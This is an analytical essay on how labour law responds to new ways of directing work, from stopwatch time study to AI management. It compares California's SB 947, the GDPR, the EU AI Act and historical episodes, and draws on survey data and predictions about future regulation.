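European courts have made it harder for an employer to get around the word "solely" by having a manager sign off on the software's decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scored how likely people were to repay loans. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions, but the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a manager who dismisses whoever the software ranks last. An Amsterdam court had already taken a similar view of Uber's dismissals.

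The SCHUFA test and California's phrase "primarily relies" cover much the same situations. But a California employer may go ahead once someone has corroborated the output, whereas an EU employer needs one of the exceptions. Workers in the EU can also sue for compensation or complain to a regulator.

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states, and employers and workers' representatives through collective agreements, set more specific rules on employees' data, so national rules differ considerably. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a rule does not count as more specific if it only repeats the GDPR's general terms. In 2024 it held that works agreements must still meet the GDPR's general standards, in a case about a German company that had put staff records into new personnel software under such an agreement. The worker who brought the case eventually won €200 because the company had transferred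 more of his data than the agreement allowed.

### The AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classifies most AI for managing workers as high-risk, including systems that recruit people, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. The company that develops the system must test it, manage its risks and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer must assign oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it. Before using the system, the employer must also inform workers and their representatives, whereas SB 947 does not require advance notice. A worker can later ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision.

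The Act also requires developers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. This precaution is sensible but probably weak, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias.

These duties were scheduled to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the reported new date for employment systems is 2 December 2027, five months after California's law takes effect.

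| | SB 947 | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | July 2027 | May 2018 | December 2027, as reported |
| Systems covered | Scores and recommendations from AI or data analysis | Any automated processing of personal data | AI only |
| Human role | Corroborate before discipline or dismissal | Decide, unless an exception applies | Oversee the system in use |
| Notice before use | No | Yes, for solely automated decisions | Yes |
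| Main enforcers | Labor Commissioner and prosecutors | Workers and data protection authorities | National authorities |

The Act's definition of AI leaves out some of the simplest tools. A program that sends a warning after three missed targets is probably not covered, because it follows a rule a manager wrote, although the warning has the same effect on the worker as one from an AI system.

### The argument that data rights are the wrong tool

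Veena Dubal, the law professor who compared platforms to machines, argues in *Data Laws at Work* (2025) that rights of this kind are based on a mistake about employment, because the GDPR and the AI Act treat workers like consumers, who can read a notice and take their business elsewhere. The law places employees under the employer's direction, and someone who needs the wage cannot refuse a monitoring system even after learning how it works.

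Her main evidence is the litigation by Uber and Ola drivers in Europe. With help from the campaigning organisation Worker Info Exchange and a drivers' union, they won important judgments giving them access to data on pay and dismissals. But they have not been able to use those judgments to reduce the harm systematically. Companies sent incomplete records or files that the drivers could not analyse. Uber released vehicle sensor data in 2019 but not in the following two years, and drivers could not tell whether it had stopped collecting the data or was withholding it.

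She adds that software often judges workers by comparing them with one another. Taylor's system gave workers a known task that they could meet, but a ranking makes the standard depend on everyone else's speed, so telling workers how it operates may just make them all work faster. In the California quota case, for example, Amazon's defence was that it had no fixed quota and compared people with their colleagues. Dubal concludes that legislators should prohibit harmful practices directly, as older factory laws did, instead of requiring companies to reveal them.

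The argument is convincing on consent and disclosure, but article 22 goes further by restricting what employers may do. Dutch regulators have fined Uber for automated dismissals since her essay appeared, but the fine punished how Uber made its decisions. Uber could presumably have dismissed many of the same drivers on the same grounds if its staff had reviewed the cases properly. A right to human review does little for a worker when the standard itself is unreasonable.

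### The Quality Jobs Act and the case for bargaining

The European Commission is preparing a law that could cover all employers. In July 2026 it opened the second round of consultation on a Quality Jobs Act, which has algorithmic management and AI as one of its five subjects, according to *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a European Parliament briefing. The Commission had not decided whether to propose one directive or several, according to *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped to adopt the proposal in early December. As of 5 December the Commission does not appear to have published it, so its requirements are not yet known.

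The tools are already common. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey in which 42 per cent of small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger "mid-caps" said they used AI or algorithmic management, and 36 per cent said they used it to monitor performance. If the 36 per cent refers only to firms that use the technology, about 15 per cent of all firms surveyed monitor performance this way. The survey left out the largest companies, where such systems are probably more common.

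Aloisi and De Stefano point out that an employer can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. Suppose a claims handler settles 40 claims in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. Her employer introduces AI that saves four minutes a claim by drafting the letters, and raises the target to 60. But checking each draft takes her two minutes, so each claim takes ten minutes and she can finish only 48. The software records this accurately, and a human reviewer would confirm that she missed the target, so neither article 22 nor SB 947 would help her.

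A worker needs a way to challenge the target itself. Car workers at GM can do this through the grievance procedure on production standards, with access to the company's time studies. The bargaining that Aloisi and De Stefano propose would let other workers do something similar. They also want minimum rights for every worker, including an independent human review and a duty on employers to suspend harmful systems. Employers would also remain responsible for software they bought.

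Bargaining would address problems that data rights miss, but about three quarters of workers in the EU do not belong to a union. Many of them still have a works council or a collective agreement. For the rest, the minimum rights would matter more.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC 2026) wants binding law. In July it objected that the Commission was also considering non-legislative measures, which in its view had not worked before. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, has opposed new legislation on algorithmic management because it thinks existing data protection, safety and AI rules are enough. The federation is right that safety law already requires employers to consider the pace of work, but that law gives the claims handler no procedure for disputing the pace of her own work.

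The Platform Work Directive took five years to go from the Commission's draft to the deadline for member states to put it into national law. At that pace, a directive proposed this month would bind employers in about December 2031.

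## What the nine episodes have in common and where they differ

A European directive that binds employers in 2031 would come about seven years after a 2024 survey found management software in most firms in four large EU countries. That would be fairly quick, since the median lag in the table below between a method's wide use and the first binding rule on it is about 13 years.

Two of the nine episodes have two rows each because they each produced two rules with very different dates. A dash means that no date is clear enough to use. Employers' ownership of know-how and the legal test of employment have no row because judges developed both case by case, and neither was a response to a single new method.

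| Episode | Wide use | Organised protest | First binding rule | First enforcement | Lag in years | Doctrine | Who pushed | Who resisted | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopwatch in US arsenals | 1911 | 1911 | 1915 | 1915 | 4 | Ban | Machinists' union, American Federation of Labor | Army ordnance officers, Taylor's circle | Nothing since 1949 |
| US work accidents | Late 1860s | 1868 | 1910, New York | About 1911 | 42 | Fixed payment per injury | Reformers, many employers, unions from about 1909 | Railways, most unions before 1909 | State compensation laws |
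| US line speed | About 1920 | 1936 | 1937, GM contract | – | 17 | Duty to bargain | Car workers' union | GM | Right to challenge and strike over standards |
| US unpaid minutes | 1910s | 1940s lawsuits | 1938 | By 1946 | About 25 | Pay for time worked | Unions | Employers, Congress in 1947 | Pay for main work, seldom for walking or queues |
| German line pace | 1950s | 1973 | 1973, regional agreement | – | About 20 | Minimum rest, duty to agree | IG Metall | Metal employers | Five minutes' rest an hour |
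| German monitoring devices | Late 1970s | – | 1972 | 1975 | Rule came first | Works council's consent | Brandt's coalition, then judges | Employers | The same rule, now applied to AI |
| US repetitive strain | Early 1980s | – | 1997, California; 2001, federal | Never, federally | 15 to 20 | Health standard | Safety regulator, unions | Business groups, Congress | Voluntary guidelines, a few state rules |
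| US warehouse quotas | About 2017 | – | 2022, California | 2024 | 5 | Disclosure, limits on quotas | Unions | Amazon | Laws in seven states |
| US computer monitoring | Mid-1980s | 1980s | 1998, Connecticut | – | 13 | Notice | Telephone workers' union, 9 to 5, civil liberties groups | Banks, telemarketers, Chamber of Commerce | Notice laws in three states |
| Platform work | About 2015 | 2016 | 2021, Spain | – | 6 | Presumption of employment | Couriers, unions, judges | Delivery and ride companies | Spanish law, EU directive |
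| AI in ordinary jobs | By 2024 | 2025 | 2027, California | None yet | 3 | Human check | California unions | Chamber of Commerce, Uber, Lyft | Takes effect in July 2027 |

### How far the dates can move

Every lag depends on the year chosen for when a method came into wide use, and in most rows another year is defensible. Counting from Taylor's first trials in 1883 makes the arsenal lag 32 years instead of 4. For line speed, counting from Ford's first moving line adds seven years to the American lag, and counting from Opel's first line in 1924 raises the German lag from 20 years to 49. The accident lag is instead counted from the first national union demand. Counting from 1842, when Massachusetts judges left the injured engineer Farwell to bear his own loss, would make it 68 years.

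The date for warehouse quotas is weaker still. It comes from dismissals at one Amazon site, and if similar quotas were already common in 2010, the lag was 12 years instead of 5. The lag for AI could be shorter than the table shows. Europe's data protection law has restricted fully automated dismissals since 2018, and in 2023 UPS drivers won a contract clause against discipline based solely on technology. Both rules came before the wide use that the table assumes.

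These choices change the ranking as well as the numbers, most of all for the arsenal ban. Ogburn's cultural lag hypothesis had the same problem. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how the idea stayed popular from the 1920s to the 1950s, reports that critics had soundly attacked it as subjective. The years of the first strike and the first statute are much easier to agree on, so the interval between them is a better basis for comparing speed.

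### Who waited

Some rules came very soon after the first organised protest. GM signed its contract less than three months after the sit-down began in Flint, and the German metal employers settled in October 1973, the same month as the strike. In both countries nearly the whole lag had passed before anyone stopped work, so the 17 and 20 years mostly measure how long workers took to organise around the pace of the line and become able to halt production.

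Workers who needed a legislature to act waited longer. The Watertown moulders walked out in August 1911, and Congress passed the ban in March 1915. Spain's couriers gained a presumption of employment five years after the first European delivery strike. Accident victims waited 42 years from the first national demand, though the unions spent much of that time asking for a different law.

Congress gave employers relief quickly on three occasions. It cancelled the pottery workers' claims after eleven months, overrode the *Silk* ruling on employee status in just under a year, and repealed the ergonomics standard four months after the safety regulator published it. No statute that workers won came as quickly. But employers have waited as long as anyone for changes to older, more familiar rules. Italy's flat ban on equipment meant for watching workers stood for 45 years, and German employers still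 complain about a 1975 interpretation of the device rule.

The three most recent rows have lags of 3, 5 and 6 years, so the law may be getting faster. But each lag runs only to the first rule in one state or country, and five years after California passed its warehouse quota law, most American states have nothing like it. The recent laws' requirements are also easier to legislate, because a written notice or a manager's review needs no insurance fund or tribunal.

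The enforcement column has the least data. California took a little over two years to fine Amazon under its quota law, and German judges took three years to apply the device rule. Nobody published the first successful grievance under the two rules that began as union contracts, and no enforcement date is available for the notice laws either.

### Bans, prices and procedures

A rule on directing work can ban the method, put a price on it, or add a procedure that the employer must follow first. Only one of the eleven rules in the table banned a method outright, and it applied to a single employer, the government itself. Four put a price on an injury, an hour, a job that strains the body, or the use of couriers without employing them. Five added a procedure. The German agreement of 1973 combined a price and a procedure, since the rest minutes cost money and staffing the line required the works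 council's agreement.

By the definition used here, the law absorbed the method in ten of the eleven rows. Bans appear elsewhere in the record, but on narrower things that few companies needed, such as lie detectors and software that infers emotions. Legislators have also banned particular uses of a method, such as quotas that leave workers no time to use the toilet, while still allowing scanners and quotas in general.

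When the law puts a price on injuries, the employer pays for every reported one whether or not the injured worker understands the system, so managers always have a reason to change the job. A procedure works only if someone starts it, and its effect depends heavily on what happens if the worker's side says no. At GM the union can strike over a production standard. In Germany the scanner stays off until the works council agrees or a neutral chair decides. Those procedures date from 1937 to 1973, and in all of them an elected body acts for the workers. The law has kept adding procedures, but the three American rules on software since 1998 (monitoring notices, quota disclosure and the human check on dismissals) have weaker backing because they rely on one worker, or on an official with many other cases, to act.

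Governments have also seldom written new doctrine for AI. The OECD's *Recent policy developments on AI in the labour market* (2026), which covers the G7 countries, the EU and some Latin American economies, found that these governments mostly deal with AI at work through existing labour law, and that AI-specific rules on privacy, transparency and accountability are still emerging. Germany's 1972 device rule is the clearest example in the table of existing law applied to AI.

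### Which alliances produced lasting rules

The rules that have lasted longest also gave employers something. Workers' compensation ended negligence lawsuits. GM's contract bound the union to stop slowdowns, and a German union may not strike over a matter that a current agreement settles. Employers saw only cost and a second layer of compensation in the American ergonomics standard, which lasted 63 days. The standard also depended on a regulator more than any other rule in the table did, and it had neither a strike nor any employers behind it.

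The pattern has exceptions. The arsenal ban gave the Army nothing it wanted, yet it seems to have lasted 34 years, because the unions' allies in Congress kept renewing it. Judges created the economic-reality test without a strike or a bargain, and federal courts have used it since 1947.

Unions pushed in nearly every row, but that alone can't explain which rules passed, because they pushed just as hard for the federal monitoring bill, which failed. At Flint and in Stuttgart they could stop production. In the accident, wage and platform cases they could rely on a steady supply of lawsuits, their own or other people's. Lawsuits are risky, though. They made employers in the accident cases readier to accept a new system, but in 1947 they led Congress to cancel the claims.

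Only the accident laws allow a statistical test of what made legislators act, because so many states passed one within a few years. *State Timing of Policy Adoption* (Pavalko, 1989) uses event-history analysis to model how long states took to adopt these laws between 1909 and 1929. States acted sooner where productivity was high, where accident victims often sued, and where nonfarm workers outnumbered farm workers. The presence and interests of business and labour groups did not affect how quickly states acted.

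That result is a problem for any history told through unions and employers' associations, including much of this one. It may mean that these groups shaped the content of the laws, while the burden of accidents and lawsuits determined their timing. Fishback and Kantor, in *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*, describe the law as in effect a contract between the two sides. If both sides expected to gain, the stronger lobby did not necessarily decide the date. However, Pavalko's finding is about a single reform, and nobody could run the same test on the GM contract or the arsenal ban, because each happened only once.

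### Whether practice changed

The evidence that the rules changed what managers do is uneven. Workers' compensation laws clearly raised payments to injured workers' families. The arsenal ban ended premium work at Watertown but did little to slow the spread of stopwatch timing elsewhere. For software that directs work, the best evidence compares countries at a single point in time, and most of it comes from a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

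Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu published the survey in 2025 as *Algorithmic management in the workplace*. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, the polling company Ipsos questioned mid-level managers at workplaces with 20 or more people, covering 6,047 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States, between June and August 2024. The managers said which of 15 uses of software their firms had, from allocating shifts to punishing poor performance. The software did not have to involve AI.

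| Firms using software to | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do any of the 15 tasks | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instruct workers | 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Track the speed of work | 72% | 15% | – |
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% | – |
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

The first four rows appear in the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a summary of the survey, and the last three in Stan's article. The figures for sanctions are so far apart that they need checking against the summary, which puts the share of firms using software for sanctions at 14 per cent across all six countries. If each country counts equally, Stan's figures give the same average, (67 + 4 × 4 + 1) ÷ 6 = 14.

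Most firms in five of the six countries have some such software, so no legal system in the survey except perhaps Japan's has kept it out. But firms use it differently across countries. About three quarters of American firms that use any tool use one to punish workers, compared with about one in twenty in Europe and about one in forty in Japan. OECD's *AI and work* found that 76 per cent of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, while three to five was usual in Europe.

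That fits a history of absorption, in which the law accepts the method but restricts some of its uses. But the survey covers only one point in time, so it can't show that any firm changed its behaviour because of a rule. Comparing the European countries also gives reason for caution. German works councils have the strongest veto over monitoring, and German firms report the least monitoring, but their 64 per cent is only seven points below the French figure. Evaluation tools are rarest in Italy, at 27 per cent.

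### Other explanations for the gap

The headline on Stan's article attributes the difference between American and European firms to "the law", a view the article credits to the OECD. The summary is more cautious, listing regulation as one possible cause of low adoption of the more intrusive tools, along with the attitudes of firms and workers and the extent of talks between them.

If law is the cause, it may be dismissal law rather than the law on software. Most American employment is at will, so a low score can lead straight to dismissal. In most of Europe, a manager may have to defend the decision before a judge, and a ranking produced by a program is a poor defence. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine critical of European dismissal rules, puts the number of Americans fired each month at ten times the German figure per head. Japan also fits this account. It has neither the EU's data rules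 nor German-style works councils, but its courts require good grounds for dismissal, and its firms hardly use software for sanctions. However, dismissal law can't explain why American firms are also more than six times as likely to use software to reward people, since employers don't need grounds to give a bonus.

Union coverage is another possible explanation, since collective agreements reach far more workers in the four European countries than in American private industry. But the software is not rare where unions are strong. FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024), a survey of over 6,000 union members in four Nordic countries by a European think tank and its partners, found that 76 per cent of those in sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing experienced at least one form of algorithmic management. De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025), in *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and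 algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament, report that unionised workplaces often have more of it. Company size must explain some of this, because large companies adopt these tools more and are easier to organise. Unions could still affect which tools a firm buys. Among firms without any of these tools, staff resistance was the second most common reason managers gave, after cost, in every country except the United States, where it was a lack of skills.

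Employers may also have doubts. Aloisi and De Stefano cite a survey in which nearly half of EU employers said they distrusted AI for decisions about staff. In Germany, the causes would be hard to separate, because the country has had a national data protection act since 1978 (Equitable Growth, *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*), as well as works councils and rules on dismissal.

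The survey may also overstate how much firms use the software, because managers were answering for their whole firm. An American manager who says yes to ten or more of the 15 questions may be describing a large software package with most of its functions unused. In the United States, about a third of working adults told Equitable Growth (2024), a think tank in Washington, that software managed their tasks or schedules, far below the 90 per cent of firms said to have such tools. The two figures measure different things, since a firm counts in full even if it uses a tool in only one department. Workers also miss some of the software's use. De Micheli and colleagues note that many managers think their staff know about the software, while surveys of workers suggest that many don't.

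European surveys disagree just as badly. De Micheli and colleagues compared four 2024 surveys that asked about algorithmic management. One found that it affected 42.3 per cent of EU workers and another 51.3 per cent, but a survey of employers found it at only 14.5 per cent of firms. A separate study for the European Commission, reported by Desmarais (2025), found it in a quarter of workplaces. The OECD asked about software that "partially or fully" automates a task, which includes an ordinary rota program. Countries also rank differently across surveys. Denmark has the highest share in the first survey, at 70.1 per cent, but is below the EU average in the second, at 47 per cent. A difference of a few points between France and Germany therefore means very little. The gap between 67 and 4 per cent on sanctions is too large to attribute to wording, though its exact size is uncertain.

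Employer surveys provide their weakest evidence on whether procedures work. In the OECD survey, 63 per cent of firms said they consulted workers about these tools, but TUAC points out that the firms mainly consulted managers. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed workers in British telecoms and finance call centres. More than 80 per cent of respondents worked under constant voice recording, usually with software that scores the mood of the call. Their representatives often heard about AI only after the company had decided to adopt it. Workers disliked the tools less where managers could correct the software's mistakes and staff could challenge a score. This gives some support for human review, although workers who feel better about a scoring system may still be scored wrongly.

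### What the sample leaves out

Six of the nine episodes are American, and the others come from Germany, the EU and its neighbours, with brief coverage of Italy. All these places are rich and have working courts and legal unions. China, India and Brazil have more factory and delivery workers than all these places combined, and the episodes don't show how law responds where independent unions cannot operate or most work is informal.

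The episodes are also not independent, so they carry less information than nine separate cases would. The American Federation of Labor appears in three of them, Congress decided the outcome of four, and German judges relied on their 1975 ruling about a machine recorder when personnel software arrived.

A more serious limit is that the nine episodes include only changes that somebody fought over, so they cannot show how often a new way of directing work leads to a law. Most changes in management probably led to neither a fight nor a law. Congress never restricted Taylor's planning department or his instruction cards, for example, though these arguably took more control of the job away from workers than the stopwatch did.

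## How far the record predicts the law of AI that directs work

Five patterns in the nine episodes can serve as predictions about AI that directs work, and events between 2015 and 2026 can test them. The predictions rest only on the eight rows of the comparison table that are not about warehouse quotas, platform work or AI, so that the test is not circular. The test is still easy to pass, because anyone writing such predictions in 2026 already knows most of the results.

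| Prediction | Basis in the earlier episodes | Result, 2015 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures arrive before limits on pace | GM's 1937 contract let workers challenge the pace but set no maximum | Borne out |
| The first rules cover a small, conspicuous group | Government arsenals; the dangerous trades in New York's 1910 compensation law | Borne out in the US, contradicted in the EU |
| Employers get the changes they want fastest | Congress in 1947, 1948 and 2001 | Borne out |
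| Rules last where workers have a permanent body to use them | GM's union; German works councils | Undecided |
| The law accepts the method and regulates its terms | Seven of the eight rows | Borne out |

### How the predictions did

Legislators have again required procedures before limiting pace. In 2021 California dropped a plan for a safety standard on quota work but kept the duty to disclose quotas. New York required disclosure in 2023, and a year later it required large warehouse companies to reduce the risk of strain. SB 947 restricts how an employer may use a score to dismiss someone, but not how demanding the standard behind the score can be. The final text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy lets employers that give its notices skip similar notices under other state laws, except for quotas, so warehouse companies must still disclose those.

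The prediction that law would cover a conspicuous group first fits the United States, where California regulated warehouses five years before employers in general. In the EU, the data protection rule on automated decisions has covered every kind of worker since 2018 and carried over much of a 1995 directive. European labour law singled out couriers and other platform workers only later. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, an article on a labour law blog, calls the result a mismatch because people who face much the same software have different rights depending on whether they work through a platform.

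The article suggests that Convention 193, the new global treaty on platform work, could become a benchmark for other workplaces, and compares it with the Domestic Workers Convention of 2011. That treaty covered one group but anticipated problems that the ILO later addressed for workers generally, as in its 2019 convention on violence and harassment at work. The article also warns against copying every platform rule, since an ordinary workplace may already have its own ways to appeal.

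The EU's AI Act gives the clearest evidence on speed. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties on employment systems were due to start, and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The change took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025, while the Platform Work Directive took five years to get from draft to deadline. But delay is easier to legislate than a new right. Lobbying was also not the only cause of the postponement, because the technical standards that AI developers needed were late.

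American employers also moved quickly. Only ten months after a state law took effect that threatened to make many app drivers employees, Californians passed a ballot measure that kept them as contractors. The best evidence on the other side is SB 947. McNerney introduced it on 2 February 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*, and the governor signed it less than a year after vetoing its predecessor. But it became law quickly because it conceded most of the governor's and employers' objections.

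It is still unclear whether rules last longer where workers have a permanent body to use them, because most of the relevant rules are only a few years old. Germany's device rule survived and gained an amendment on AI. Italy dropped its flat ban on monitoring equipment in 2015, even though unions had representatives in many workplaces. In the United States, Marriott's hotel cleaners went on strike in 2018 after complaining about an app that sent them to rooms in what often seemed a random order. Rogers notes that their union won a right to early consultation on new technology, but it remains to be seen whether such clauses will survive later rounds of bargaining.

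*Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, by Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, compares negotiations on several continents and finds that they achieved more where employers could not easily move the work elsewhere, where institutions supported collective representation, and where unions included vulnerable workers. This fits the prediction, but it doesn't show how long the results lasted.

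The law also continued to accept the method. No legislature banned scoring workers with software, although California now bans emotion software at work, and its new AB 1331 generally prohibits surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. But the older episodes don't predict one group of California's 2026 laws. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists a law that stops the California State University from replacing its teaching staff with AI, another that requires public school employees to be people, and a third that keeps clinical decisions with licensed professionals. These laws protect certain jobs from software but do little about how software directs workers.

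### Whether AI continues Taylorism

The predictions are more reliable if AI continues the older methods than if it breaks with them. Rani and Williams argue that it continues them, tracing today's tools back to scientific management. They want researchers to study ordinary office software as well as products sold for managing people, and consider it crucial to ask how far existing rules already apply. German judges, for example, applied a 1972 law to personnel software and then to AI.

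The law professor Adams-Prassl argues in *What If Your Boss Was an Algorithm?* that AI that makes management decisions is a break from the past and "not merely a return to (digital) Taylorism". He accepts that app work is mostly a new version of older insecure work, and that courts can deal with it by enforcing existing law consistently. He gives four main reasons for thinking that AI management is different.

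- Reasons: Taylor's observer decided in advance what to measure. Machine learning finds statistical patterns and keeps adjusting which facts count, so the reason for a dismissal may be impossible to recover a few days later.
- Discrimination: the law usually looks for causes, but these systems find correlations. A program might dismiss people who like sugary drinks because that taste predicts disability in old age.
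- Responsibility: a company that hides its control behind a sham contract uses a legal device, which a judge can disregard. When software makes the decision, the employer, the designer and the supplier of flawed training data may each have contributed to the mistake.
- Cost: he thinks Taylorism failed partly because watching each worker was expensive. With software, monitoring one more person costs almost nothing.

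The argument about cost is right about software, but it overstates how completely Taylorism failed. By 1928 more than half of the largest American manufacturers had incentive pay, much of it based on time study. Responsibility is also easier to assign than it seems, at least for the dismissed worker, because the employer dismissed them, whoever supplied the score. It is harder to assign when the employer tries to recover the cost from the supplier.

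His main example also supports the case for continuity better than it supports his own. Amazon's letter about its Baltimore warehouse said the system generated a termination notice once someone had six written warnings in twelve months, or two final ones. A clerk in Taylor's planning department could have applied that rule with a card index. The Eurofound literature review *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* counts simple rule-based programs as algorithmic management because they too have significant effects on workers. Much of the software that directs people today therefore belongs with the older methods. The argument for a break applies to systems whose scores come from machine learning, and to AI agents that judge a case in their own words.

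The labour historian Akgöz (2024), in *Old Wine in New Bottles, or Novel Challenges?*, complicates both positions. She points out that planters and colonial employers used standardised tasks, and even the stopwatch, on unfree workers long before European factories adopted them. Taylorism also varied by country and changed over time. In one of her examples, quality testers in the Berlin office of a Chinese-owned video game company have a works council, the first of its kind in the industry in Europe, while "gold farmers" in China, who play games to collect virtual goods for sale, work under very different conditions. Akgöz traces the difference to what German workers won after 1918.

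If she is right, it is more useful to ask which country's version of Taylorism AI continues than whether it continues Taylorism. A prediction based on American arsenals and car plants may be fairly accurate for Ohio but inaccurate for Berlin.

### How weak labour law shapes the technology

Rogers argues that labour law affects which technologies reach the workplace, whereas the idea of a lag assumes that technology arrives by itself and the law responds. Employers adopt new systems to get more output from the same input and to gain power over their workers, and most systems do both to some extent. His historical example is Cyrus McCormick, a nineteenth-century maker of farm machinery, who installed moulding machines that cost more and were less precise than the best available but allowed him to keep the union out of his plant.

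American law makes the second purpose easy to pursue, because non-union employers rarely need their workers' agreement. Rogers expects profit-seeking firms to invest relatively more in raising productivity where the law gives workers more power.

His best comparison is between call centres that serve the same companies in Germany and the United States. American centres split the work into narrow jobs with tight discipline and individual incentives. German ones gave workers broader skills and more discretion, partly because works councils limited monitoring. Uber took much the same software everywhere, but responses to it differed. American cities and states mostly accommodated it, organised taxi firms in Germany united to block it, and Sweden let it operate but made it pay its taxes.

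The evidence is only suggestive, because countries differ in training, wages and much else. Rogers claims only that law shifts the balance between the two purposes at the margin. The OECD survey of managers, published five years after his article, is consistent with that claim. It found that American firms were far more likely than European ones to use software to punish workers.

If Rogers is right, the older rules affect the law on AI in two ways. The decisions that let employers dismiss people for slowdowns, or install monitoring without consent, left American workers with fewer protections and also gave software companies a market for the harshest products. A legislator in Ohio would then have to regulate a harsher version of the technology than a legislator in Stuttgart, and employers in Ohio would depend on it more.

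### What could change the lag

Software changes faster than statutes. California's legislature first passed a bill on automated dismissals in September 2025, and its successor takes effect 22 months later. In that time a supplier can change how its product scores people many times. The closest precedent is Germany's 1972 rule, which kept up with new technology because its term "technical devices" covered later inventions. Rapid change in software therefore makes the law lag further behind mainly where lawmakers define the technology too specifically. SB 947 covers systems that issue "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. That fits scoring software well, but an AI agent might write a ten-page account of a worker's year without recommending anything, and a court would have to decide whether the law covers the account.

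Many employers buy these systems from outside companies, so a supplier they do not control may set the rules of the job. Adams-Prassl quotes one entrepreneur's vision of "management in a box" for small businesses. The closest precedent is Charles Bedaux, whose consultants set job times for more than 200 American companies. Workers fought his methods plant by plant because they could not bargain with him and no law regulated his firm. Otis Elevator had a file that it kept from its union, but a manager today may not have the equivalent. Outside suppliers therefore lengthen the lag where the law covers only employers, as SB 947 mostly does. They could shorten it in the EU, because the AI Act puts duties on developers and one rule can reach all of a supplier's customers.

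When a manager cannot explain why software marked a worker down, the problem resembles one at Fafnir, a ball-bearing maker that could not explain some of its job times. The union's remedy there was to time the jobs itself. A union cannot check a machine-learning score that way, because the score may depend on thousands of other people's records.

How opaque software affects the lag before the law responds depends on the law of dismissal. It shortens the lag in Europe, because courts there can reject an inexplicable score without waiting for a new statute. It lengthens the lag in the United States, because a worker dismissed at will may never learn that there was something to complain about.

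Lower union coverage lengthens the delay before the law responds almost everywhere. The nearest precedent is computer monitoring in the 1980s, when few office workers had a union, and even the first state law requiring notice of monitoring took about 13 years. The legal scholar Zoe Adams argues in *Algorithmic Management* that the software itself also makes protest harder, because it gives each worker different instructions, nudges and penalties, leaving them fewer shared grievances to organise around.

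Unions can still lobby for people who are not members. The California federation and the Teamsters sponsored SB 947, which covers union and non-union employees, and they won it without a strike. Lower union coverage therefore delays rules that workers win by striking more than it delays statutes in states where unions have political allies.

The most serious difference is that AI may replace the people who would have protested. The assembly line still needed workers, so a few thousand of them could stop General Motors. Suppose 100 people answer all the calls at a call centre, and AI then takes over 60 per cent of the calls. If the 40 people who remain go on strike, the company can still answer that 60 per cent.

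Coal mining is the closest precedent. Akgöz describes a strike by West Virginia miners in the late 1940s against a cutting machine they called the "man-killer", which became known as the first automation strike. In 1950 their union accepted mechanisation in return for higher wages and a fund for health care and pensions. Employment in American soft-coal mining then fell by more than half within ten years. The miners who kept their jobs gained a good deal, but the union had far fewer members to contest anything later.

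American labour law would do little to slow a repeat. Rogers notes that since 1981 employers have had to bargain over technology that displaces workers only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business, though they must still negotiate over the effects, such as severance pay. SB 951, another of California's new laws, adds information about AI to the notices employers already give before large layoffs. The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 951 and SB 947 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

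Replacing workers with software thus further delays rules on how software directs people, though legislators may act faster on replacement itself. Laws that reserve jobs for people have a precedent in the minimum train crews that several states required in the early twentieth century. The railways fought those laws for decades, and in 1964 California's voters approved a repeal that the railways backed.

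Companies may also cut managers. Akgöz cites the sociologist Harold Wilensky, who predicted in 1960 that automation would let senior managers control middle managers much as scientific management had let supervisors control workers. A law that relies on a human check is effective only if the reviewer understands the work. If companies cut their supervisors, the review required by SB 947 will fall to people who know the work only through the software's output.

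### Tests with dates

SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027. If legislators postpone or narrow it before then, that would be more evidence that the changes employers want come fastest. California's first large fine under the quota law came 28 months after that law took effect. At the same pace, the first large fine under SB 947 would come in about November 2029. The Labor Commissioner can act sooner by ordering temporary relief during an investigation, which might keep a dismissed worker in the job. If the Commissioner does this regularly, the human check will matter much more than one would expect from a $500 penalty.

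Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that, under the amended AI Act, the duties for employment systems start on 2 December 2027. A second postponement would strengthen the same prediction about employers. If the date holds, employers across the EU will have to tell workers before using a high-risk system, and procedures will have spread well beyond platforms.

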